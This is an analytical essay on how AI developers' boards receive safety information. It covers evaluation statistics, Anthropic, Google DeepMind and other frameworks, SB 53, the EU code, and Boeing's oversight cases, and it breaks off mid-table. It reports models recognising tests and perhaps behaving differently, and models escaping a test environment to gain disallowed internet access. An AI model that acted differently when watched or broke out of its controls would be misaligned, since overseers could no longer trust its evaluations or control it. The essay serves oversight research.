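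A model with 300 clean trials may be perfectly safe, but the trials alone can't rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred. That rate is an upper bound, not an estimate. It may be acceptable for embarrassing answers but is far too high for sabotage. Judging the risk of rare catastrophes therefore also requires other evidence, such as whether safeguards would still work if the model misbehaved.

Trials also have to be independent. If testers run ten scenarios thirty times each, they have 300 results. But if the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, those results amount to only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26%. Readers can't tell this from a summary that gives only the total number of runs.

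### Models that recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. A driver who is careful whenever a police car is behind them can have a clean record over 300 observed trips and still speed on the others, and observing more trips would not reveal the speeding.

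The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the same share applied to 300 clean trials, the model would not have considered this in only about 12. Those 12 trials alone would give an upper bound of about 22% on the rate of misbehavior, compared with 1% for all 300.

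This illustration could overstate or understate the problem. A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and it may behave well for other reasons. It may also have the same suspicion during ordinary work, which would make tests more like real use than the figure implies. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so test awareness might have affected even the remaining 12 trials.

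Monitoring a model in actual use can provide better evidence. The August Risk Report describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models, with checks after the event and controls that block some actions. A director can ask what this monitoring has caught, how much activity it covers, and whether the model behaved differently in internal use than in tests.

### When outside reviewers report

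The scaling policy allows one week to deliver the Risk Report to reviewers and 30 days for their comments. If a formal review uses all of that time, directors get the report on day 0, reviewers get it on day 7, and the reviewers' comments are published on day 37. A board that meets on day 14 would have only the company's account.

METR's work on the August report took longer. Its misalignment review appeared 67 days after publication, and its review of the research section appeared after 83. Anthropic could have published its next Risk Report as early as November 14, nine days after METR criticised the previous one. The delay was partly due to the depth of the work, since eleven weeks with internal data produced far more than a month with a document would have. A board could get both a thorough review and earlier findings if reviewers gave directors preliminary results in private while the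 longer work continued.

Under the policy, formal reviewers should assess whether the report has enough information and sound reasoning, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risks. They should also judge whether the public redactions are justified and whether any are relevant to those disagreements. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything except confidential information. These terms are stronger than METR's in October, when Anthropic held a veto over the whole review. Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, so a favourable review of one part does not mean that anyone outside Anthropic has checked the rest.

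In May, METR (2026) criticised the February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which was the main issue in METR's November findings. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, so criticism can affect the text as well as the public debate.

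### Questions for a director who is not a specialist

| Question | What a director needs to get a reliable answer |
|---|---|
| Which risk ratings changed, and what evidence changed them? | This report and the previous one |
| Does the public version give the same impression as ours? | Both versions |
| Which employees disagreed, and how did management respond? | The internal feedback |
| Do you expect to cross a threshold before the next report? | A dated forecast from management, kept for comparison |
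| How many independent trials support this claim, and how many did you discard? | Raw test records, or a reviewer who has seen them |
| How often did the model suspect a test, and did it then behave differently? | Raw transcripts and someone qualified to analyse them |
| Were the safeguards in this report switched on throughout the period? | System logs, checked by someone who does not run the safeguards |
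| Would another reasonable method give a different answer? | An outside reviewer with the underlying data |
| Did redactions remove anything that a reader would need in order to disagree? | An outside reviewer who has read both versions |

Directors can ask the first four questions at any meeting, and by asking the second and fourth in August they would have uncovered most of what METR later criticised in the wording. The question about safeguards takes more work, because the managers who answer it may mistakenly believe that every safeguard is on, as Anthropic's presumably did in February. Someone outside the teams that run the safeguards could check a few of them against the logs, which would be a small burden compared with another eleven-month gap.

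## Boards of companies for which AI is one business among several

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta develop advanced AI alongside older and larger businesses such as search, office software and social networks. Their directors oversee all of these, so they have to divide their attention between worrying test results and lawsuits, acquisitions and data centre spending. None of the three companies' safety frameworks describes a board committee like OpenAI's, which has explicit power to halt a model.

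### Alphabet's new risk committee

Alphabet owns Google and Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models. In October 2025 its board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee the company's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The committee met once before the end of that year, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The full board met eight times in 2025, and the audit committee thirteen times.

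The charter of Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee requires at least four meetings a year. It lets members inspect any company record, call any employee to a meeting and hire advisers at Alphabet's expense. Managers with authority over risk and compliance can contact members directly at any time, but a tester at Google DeepMind probably wouldn't count as one of these managers.

But the charter does not mention AI or model evaluations. Management reports to the committee "as necessary or appropriate" and answers its reasonable requests, so no particular test result triggers a briefing. The charter also excludes risks that the full board oversees directly. Alphabet told shareholders that the full board oversees AI strategy and risk, and that the committee helps with AI-related risks "as needed". The committee and the full board could therefore each assume that the other was following Gemini's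 safety tests.

The committee's three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, are also the only members of the audit committee. They should therefore know Alphabet's controls well, but their audit work already gives them a lot to read. John Hennessy, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who chairs the board, is on neither committee, though all directors can attend committee meetings.

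Hennessy's expertise is a good reason to discuss AI with the full board. The drawback is that Alphabet does not count three of the board's ten members as independent: the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The independent directors meet without them at every regular board meeting, though. Management prepares a company-wide risk assessment for the board each year, but a model could be tested and released between assessments.

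### Where the trail from Google DeepMind stops

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out what happens if tests suggest that a new Gemini model could soon give substantial help with severe cyberattacks. If a test result passes an "alert threshold", staff assess how close the model is to a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a dangerous level of ability, and then prepare a response plan. If the model has reached that level, they add safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" must accept that risk before the company releases the model externally.

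The framework doesn't identify this function. An earlier version named three possible bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind removed the names in September 2025. In the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind added a governance section and promised clearly defined responsibilities and "escalation procedures", but did not set them out or mention Alphabet's board. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin".

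Google's *Progress Report* (2026) is more specific about releases and says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves them. The forum may be the unnamed governance function, or another body may accept the risk before the forum gives its approval. Google also obtains outside evidence. For example, it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other independent evaluators. It is not public whether directors see any of this evidence before a launch.

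Findings from these internal bodies could plausibly reach the board by two routes. One is through Kent Walker, Alphabet's chief legal officer, who co-chairs the Trust & Compliance Council. The risk committee meets privately with executives, including Walker when appropriate, so he could pass on a finding there. However, he also oversees the teams in charge of responsible AI development, so he would partly be reporting on his own staff's work.

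The other is the AGI Futures Council, whose members include senior Google managers and Alphabet directors. It advises the board and management on the long-term development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Directors on the council probably learn more about AI safety there than from ordinary board papers. But the council focuses on the long term, so they could still know little about a model due for release next month.

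The lack of a clear route matters most when the case for a release is debatable. Google DeepMind's framework, like Anthropic's, lets reviewers compare a model's risks with those of competitors' models. At Anthropic, a Risk Report that relies heavily on this comparison needs approval from the board and the Trust, but at Google DeepMind the unnamed governance function can accept the comparison.

Some thresholds have also become harder for a director to use. The framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI substantially accelerating AI research. The current version refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". METR could challenge Anthropic's August assessment partly because Anthropic had specified a factor of two. To make a similar challenge, an Alphabet director would first have to ask management what "substantially" means.

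### How twelve safety frameworks compare

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Within each part, they gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. The governance part covers decision-making, challenge to management, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

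The table shows the governance scores of seven of the developers. A score of 0% means the framework does not address the criterion, and 100% means it addresses the criterion to the highest standard.

| Developer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Outside audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 25% | 90% | 38% |
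| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 12% |

Size and experience don't seem to have raised governance scores much. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have had audit committees for many years, but G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored higher than any of them. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Most developers could therefore improve a good deal by adopting practices that others already use.

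The scores cover only written commitments, so Alphabet's risk committee could not have raised Google DeepMind's score by reviewing every Gemini model. A company also gets credit for promises it may not keep. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a public summary of a model's tests and limits.

The criteria also do not measure quality, so a framework could score well for annual outside audits even if the company chose auditors with little expertise. The scoring involves judgement. One researcher first scored the frameworks on the governance criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had contributed to G42's framework. Some scores are now out of date because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

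The ratings are best read as a list of questions to ask a company. If a company scores zero for internal audit, an investor should ask whether auditors examine its safety process, and the company may have a good answer that it never published.

### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft's framework had the highest score of the twelve for internal audit. It places AI safety under the company's normal governance procedures, including "independent internal audit". It is unclear whether the auditors assess the risks themselves or only check that staff followed the procedure, but either way they could give directors information that has not passed through the senior executives to whom Microsoft delegates release decisions. Microsoft also commits to re-evaluating models at least every six months, which would be a convenient schedule for briefing directors.

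The investors behind a 2026 proposal at Alphabet listed Microsoft among the companies that had made a board committee responsible for AI. They most likely meant its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which oversees sustainability and corporate social responsibility. A committee with that remit is well placed to discuss discrimination or AI's effects on society, but less obviously suited to examining whether a model can help someone break into a computer network.

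Meta's framework would be easier for directors to discuss than benchmark scores, because it describes the outcomes the company wants to prevent. In one, a model compromises a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Directors don't need technical training to ask how close the latest model is to doing that. Meta also commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" such an outcome. Directors would need to know what competitors' models can do, since the commitment might not apply if even one of them has similar capabilities.

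Amazon is unusually clear about who is told when an evaluation exceeds its critical threshold. The result goes to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. All of them are part of management, so directors would depend on one of them to report it to the board.

xAI, which SpaceX now owns, scored zero for reporting risks to senior management and the board. Its framework does set out the scale of misuse it wants to avoid: more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. An earlier draft also included specific capability thresholds, which xAI dropped from the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The draft was not yet binding, but this is the kind of change that directors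 should hear about from management, along with the reason for it.

### A board that makes the final decision

Naver, a South Korean internet company best known for its search engine, goes further on paper than any of these companies. Under its framework, "the board (or the risk management committee)" makes the final decisions. Stelling and colleagues gave this arrangement 90%, the same score as OpenAI's committee. But under OpenAI's framework, management makes the decisions and the board can reverse them, whereas Naver's appears to require directors to decide.

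Naver also commits to evaluating its models every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold, so directors could in principle expect new test results every quarter. But the framework scored only 10% for risk reporting to senior management and the board, and zero for internal audit. Directors would make the final decision on matters that reached them, but they would have little assurance about what those matters would be or whether anyone independent had checked the evidence. If Naver's risk management working group chooses which issues to send to directors, it could in practice decide many of them itself.

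Naver scored 10% overall, the second lowest of the twelve, because its framework has little on identifying dangerous capabilities or protecting against them. This seems fair, because directors can't make good use of the final say if the company's tests are poor.

### What shareholders have asked for

In 2026, Alphabet shareholders led by the pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked the board to add AI to the audit committee's charter. The committee would oversee the responsible development of AI and its risks to human rights, and discuss significant matters with the full board. The shareholders argued that Alphabet had created a gap in oversight in October 2025, when it removed civil and human rights from its committee charters.

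Alphabet opposed the proposal, saying that the full board already discussed AI regularly, that its directors had exceptional technical expertise, and that broadly worded charters allowed committees to be "nimble and flexible". The last point has some merit, because AI affects almost everything Alphabet does and a narrow definition could leave something out. But broad wording also makes it hard to establish later that a committee failed to do its job. The board could have kept the general wording and added a sentence about AI.

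The proposal concentrated on human rights and contained no request that directors receive the results of dangerous-capability tests. The audit committee could therefore have adopted it in full without learning that a Gemini model was close to a critical level.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reported that all ten shareholder proposals failed on June 5, including one on AI oversight. Page and Brin together hold 52.7% of the votes, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each, so they can defeat any proposal. Their votes were probably not the only reason the AI oversight proposal failed, because it still lost when the same analysis recalculated the results without the ten-vote shares. The recalculation changed only two results, on executive pay and on giving every share one vote.

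Some related requests have won even less support from investors. An earlier proposal asked Alphabet to report on how it oversees the risk of religious or political bias in generative AI, and it won 0.46% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*. At Microsoft, NLPC's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight* (2025) raised concerns that developers would train models on personal information, copyrighted works or customers' commercial data.

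Shareholders would learn more about a company's policies from reports of this kind, but the reports would not necessarily change what directors learn before a release. Shareholders could instead ask how many times a board committee discussed a frontier model's safety evaluations before the company launched the model. Alphabet already publishes how many meetings each committee holds, so it could add this figure without revealing anything about its models.

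## What California and the European Union require boards to be told

Governments have so far required AI companies to tell their directors very little about safety. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, most of the safety information that companies must disclose goes to the authorities or the public.

| | Directors | Authorities | Public |
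|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees' anonymous warnings and the company's responses, every quarter | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use of models, usually every three months | The safety framework; a report with each new model |
| EU code | Assurance that the company manages risk adequately, with no set timetable | The unredacted framework; a full report on each model, normally by its launch; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

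### California's anonymous reporting channel

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) mentions company directors only in a section on whistleblowers.

Under that section, a company must give employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report concerns anonymously. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company is breaking the law's safety rules, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". That term covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction,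 commits a serious crime, such as a cyberattack, without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. In most briefings, directors don't see both an employee's warning and management's response.

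If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. But the law does not forbid showing a chief executive a complaint about himself, and it does not specify who should run the reporting channel. A board that wants to protect staff properly would need its own rule that such complaints go straight to an independent director.

The channel could now cover a dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, if the company's published framework required the review and the model did not go through it. But the company can take up to a quarter to tell directors about a report. In late May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed models gaining disallowed internet access. If one of them had used the channel that day, the company could have waited until late August to tell directors, a month after it had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The law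 would not have required anyone to tell directors if the employee had told a manager instead.

The law also refers only to officers and directors, so Anthropic's trustees have no right to these reports. OpenAI probably has to give them to the directors of its public benefit corporation. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, should also receive them under his rights as an observer of that board.

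Enforcement is weakest for the duty to tell directors. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish its framework, follow it or report an incident, but this penalty does not cover the whistleblower section, which contains the duty to tell directors. Employees can sue over violations of that section, but the company need not say in its monthly updates whether a report reached the board. Lawmakers had earlier considered a maximum penalty of $10 million and whistleblower protection for contractors but dropped both, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

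### The Midas Project's complaint

In its published framework, a large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including "internal governance practices" to make sure staff carry out the framework. The law does not require the board to have a role, so a company could meet this requirement by describing a committee of managers.

However, a company must comply with whatever it publishes. A published promise to show directors the test results before every release would be legally enforceable. That makes the promise more valuable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to advise against it.

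The first public dispute over this duty concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

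OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company called its framework "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged having no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and on the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

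The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not rule out that its successor had this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI may always have intended this reading, but a company shouldn't decide what a safety rule means in the same week that it releases a model the rule might restrict. SB 53 does little to prevent this. It requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but OpenAI could say that it had only explained the existing text. Vague wording also makes a violation harder to prove.

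A director reading "additional safeguards: not required" would have had no sign that the launch depended on a disputed interpretation. Nolan quotes OpenAI's spokesperson on the Safety Advisory Group's judgement, but the statement does not mention the board's committee. SB 53 did not require management to tell the committee about the ambiguity. An employee who thought OpenAI was breaking its framework could have used the anonymous channel, but directors might have heard of it only after the release.

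### When the state must hear about an incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

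Deception doesn't count as an incident if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A company must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The Hugging Face incident probably fell below this threshold. There were no reported deaths or injuries and no sign of damage near $1 billion, so only the fourth definition could plausibly apply. For it to apply, OpenAI would have had to conclude that its models had deceived the company as well as broken out of their test environment, and that this showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The breakout alone would not establish deception, because a model can escape through a technical flaw without deceiving anyone.

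The EU's threshold for reporting this kind of event is much lower. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of knowing or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

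Neither set of deadlines applies to telling the board. Directors would be unwise to use California's threshold to decide which incidents they should be told about, because people may have died by the time an incident meets it. A simple rule would be for the company to send directors a copy of every incident report on the day it files the report with any authority, along with a list of the events that management decided not to report.

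New York and Illinois will soon add to these duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law omits them.

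The audits could help directors more than faster incident reports would, because an auditor can find problems that management has missed. Boards should arrange to receive the auditors' full findings directly, since a summary from management would bring back the filtering that an independent audit is meant to avoid.

### Who is responsible under the EU code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Companies can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which published it in July 2025.

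The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a commitment to define who is responsible for managing these risks at every level of the company. It uses the term "management body" for both the people who run a company and those who oversee them. In a Delaware company, the directors do most of the overseeing. A company that adopts the following arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, can presume that it has met this part of the code:

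| Responsibility | Who holds it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, or another suitable independent body | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Carrying out risk assessments and monitoring how the company manages risk |
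| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Telling the overseers whether the company's processes are adequate |

This is close to what older industries do, and stricter than most AI developers' published frameworks. But companies may meet the commitment in other ways, and the code refers to internal and external auditors only "if available". Allowing an independent body other than the board could suit Anthropic's Trust. It could also let a company keep its directors uninvolved, unless the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, insists that the body be truly independent.

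Only the assurance item in the table requires anyone to tell the board anything. The code sets no timetable for this assurance, which covers whether the company's processes are adequate. Directors could therefore receive a favourable report every year without learning that a particular model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

The code also makes management bodies responsible for checking whether people with these duties have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. OpenAI has signed the code, so the AI Office could ask how many staff support the company's Safety and Security Committee.

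### The report the regulator gets

The code guarantees the AI Office much better information than it guarantees directors. By the time a company puts a model on the EU market, it must normally give the office a Model Report with almost no redactions. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed. For OpenAI's Astra, that description should show whether the Safety and Security Committee took part.

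The report must include all test results that matter to the risks and, from each relevant test, at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. In the invented example of twenty simulated break-ins, three of which failed because of faults in the test set-up, five random samples would include at least one faulty run about 60% of the time, because the chance of missing all three is (17 × 16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about 40%. A careful reader would therefore have a good chance of spotting a problem that the summary left out.

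Anthropic's directors may wait up to seven months for a Risk Report that covers a new model. If Anthropic launches the model in Europe, the EU's AI Office should normally have a full Model Report by launch day, or within 15 business days if it accepts an interim version. Anthropic's board could ask for a copy. The company has to write the report anyway, so sending it to directors before launch would take almost no extra work.

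### Who signed, and enforcement since August 2026

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The AI Act can be enforced against a company whether or not it signs the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials focus on whether signatories follow the code. Other companies have to prove compliance in their own way and can expect more requests for information. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

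The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have a transition period (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

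The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies received requests.

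The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking by their models after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she did not mention boards. By late November the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

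On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed to some doubt about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The code is clearer, since its signatories recognise that they should manage risks during development as well as after release. But a court would have to apply the Act, which a voluntary code can't extend.

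### Useful records or more paperwork

The best argument for these duties is that a written warning makes it much harder for a director to do nothing. Directors who receive an employee's allegation and management's reply can't later claim that nobody told them, and their duty of oversight makes it legally risky to ignore a serious warning. Executives know this, so they have a reason to deal with the problem before the next quarterly report. In Europe, signatories must also keep incident documents for at least five years, and documents on a model's tests and safeguards for at least ten years after its launch.

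The opposing argument is that companies will produce documents that satisfy the rules but tell directors little. SB 53 does not require directors to discuss a warning or record what they decided, and a company could put six warnings at the back of a 300-page board pack. Staff may also write more cautiously if they know that lawyers could read their reports. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups object that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. In a 2024 letter quoted by the California Assembly, current and former OpenAI employees wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight.

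The objection that such requirements only produce paperwork is stronger against the EU's assurance reports than against California's employee warnings. An executive can approve a statement that processes are "adequate" without examining them closely. A specialist's specific allegation is harder to turn into routine language, particularly if directors receive the original. California's requirement is therefore more useful, despite its narrow scope and weak enforcement.

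But an anonymous reporting channel only works if staff use it. A quarter without reports could mean that nothing was wrong, or that nobody trusted the promise of anonymity. The EU code offers a sensible way to tell the difference. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys that ask whether staff know about the channels and feel comfortable raising concerns. Directors could ask for the survey results whenever management tells them there were no reports.

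The AI Office's early choices will partly determine how seriously companies take the EU's requirements, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. But checking what directors receive would not take many people. Signatories must keep track of their key risk decisions, so officials could pick one recent launch and ask for the papers the oversight committee read beforehand.

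## Boeing and the legal duty to monitor safety

Delaware's duty of oversight long predates any AI law and binds the directors of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Two lawsuits against Boeing's directors show what courts expect of a board on safety. The first ended in a $237.5 million settlement, after a judge accepted for the purposes of the case that the board had almost no system for hearing about unsafe aircraft. The second failed in August 2026. By then the board was receiving a lot of safety information, although a panel had still blown out of a Boeing jet in mid-air.

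### Caremark's kickbacks and Blue Bell's ice cream

The duty takes its modern form from a case in which shareholders of Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees, sued the directors for failing to supervise the company's staff. Caremark had contracts with doctors who prescribed its products to patients on government insurance, and prosecutors treated some of its payments to them as kickbacks. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid out about $250 million in total.

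In 1963 Delaware's highest court ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage". Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, wrote that directors must still try in good faith to maintain a reporting system that gives them timely, accurate information, though they can decide how detailed it should be. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. Allen thought this demanding test for liability helped shareholders, because qualified people might otherwise refuse to serve as directors. He saw almost no evidence against Caremark's directors, whose advisers had told them that the contracts were open to challenge but lawful.

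The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) explains that directors may be liable if they fail to set up a reasonable reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it or respond to red flags. Both grounds for liability require bad faith, which is much worse than carelessness.

The Delaware Supreme Court gave the first test more force in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. A listeria outbreak in 2015 killed three people, and the company recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The complaint alleged that increasingly serious food safety problems had come to light before the outbreak, but there was no record that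 the board ever discussed them, according to an article on Mondaq. The board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on food safety and no regular time for discussing it.

The directors argued that Blue Bell had to follow food safety regulations and that managers briefed them on operations. The court allowed the case to proceed anyway, because a company can comply with regulations while its board has no means of monitoring safety. Directors of an AI developer would face the same difficulty if the company sent California every required incident report but told them nothing.

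### What Boeing's directors heard about the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed on October 29, 2018, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on March 10, 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

Shareholders sued, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let their main claims against the directors go ahead under both tests. Her account of events relied on the complaint and board records the shareholders had obtained. At that stage a judge assumes specific allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. The case never reached trial, so the directors did not get to contest the allegations with evidence.

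On those assumptions, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but did not deal specifically with safety, and safety was not a regular item on the full board's agenda. Employees had no established way to bring safety complaints to directors. Management sent the board reports that touched on the 737 MAX only when it chose to, and these contained mainly favourable or strategic news. Managers had seen warning signs about the aircraft that they did not pass on to the board.

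The directors' conduct after the Lion Air crash was harder to excuse, because they now had an obvious reason to ask questions. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, assured them that the aircraft was safe. They first met to discuss the crash 25 days later, on November 23, in an optional telephone call. Zurn inferred that they had treated the crash as a public relations and litigation problem. In February 2019 they decided to put off any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs, and the second aircraft crashed the following month.

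The board had to consider whether the 737 MAX should keep flying during the crash investigation, and it could have asked Boeing's engineers about that within days. Leaving the investigation itself to specialists is often sensible, since part-time directors can't examine wreckage.

The shareholders also had to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty to monitor safety. David Calhoun, a director who later became chief executive, had told reporters that the board met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the aircraft. On the facts alleged, neither statement was true, and Zurn took them as one sign that the directors knew what they should have done. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised other boards to oversee "mission critical" product safety themselves and to document their oversight.

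### The settlement and the Aerospace Safety Committee

The directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million to Boeing itself, because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The settlement also gave a formal remit to the Aerospace Safety Committee, a board committee that Boeing had set up in August 2019. Boeing committed to having at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and separated the roles of chief executive and chair (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). A new internal safety organisation reported to the chief engineer and the committee.

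Zurn's 2026 opinion describes the resulting briefings in more detail than any AI developer has published about its own:

| Briefing | What it covered | When it came |
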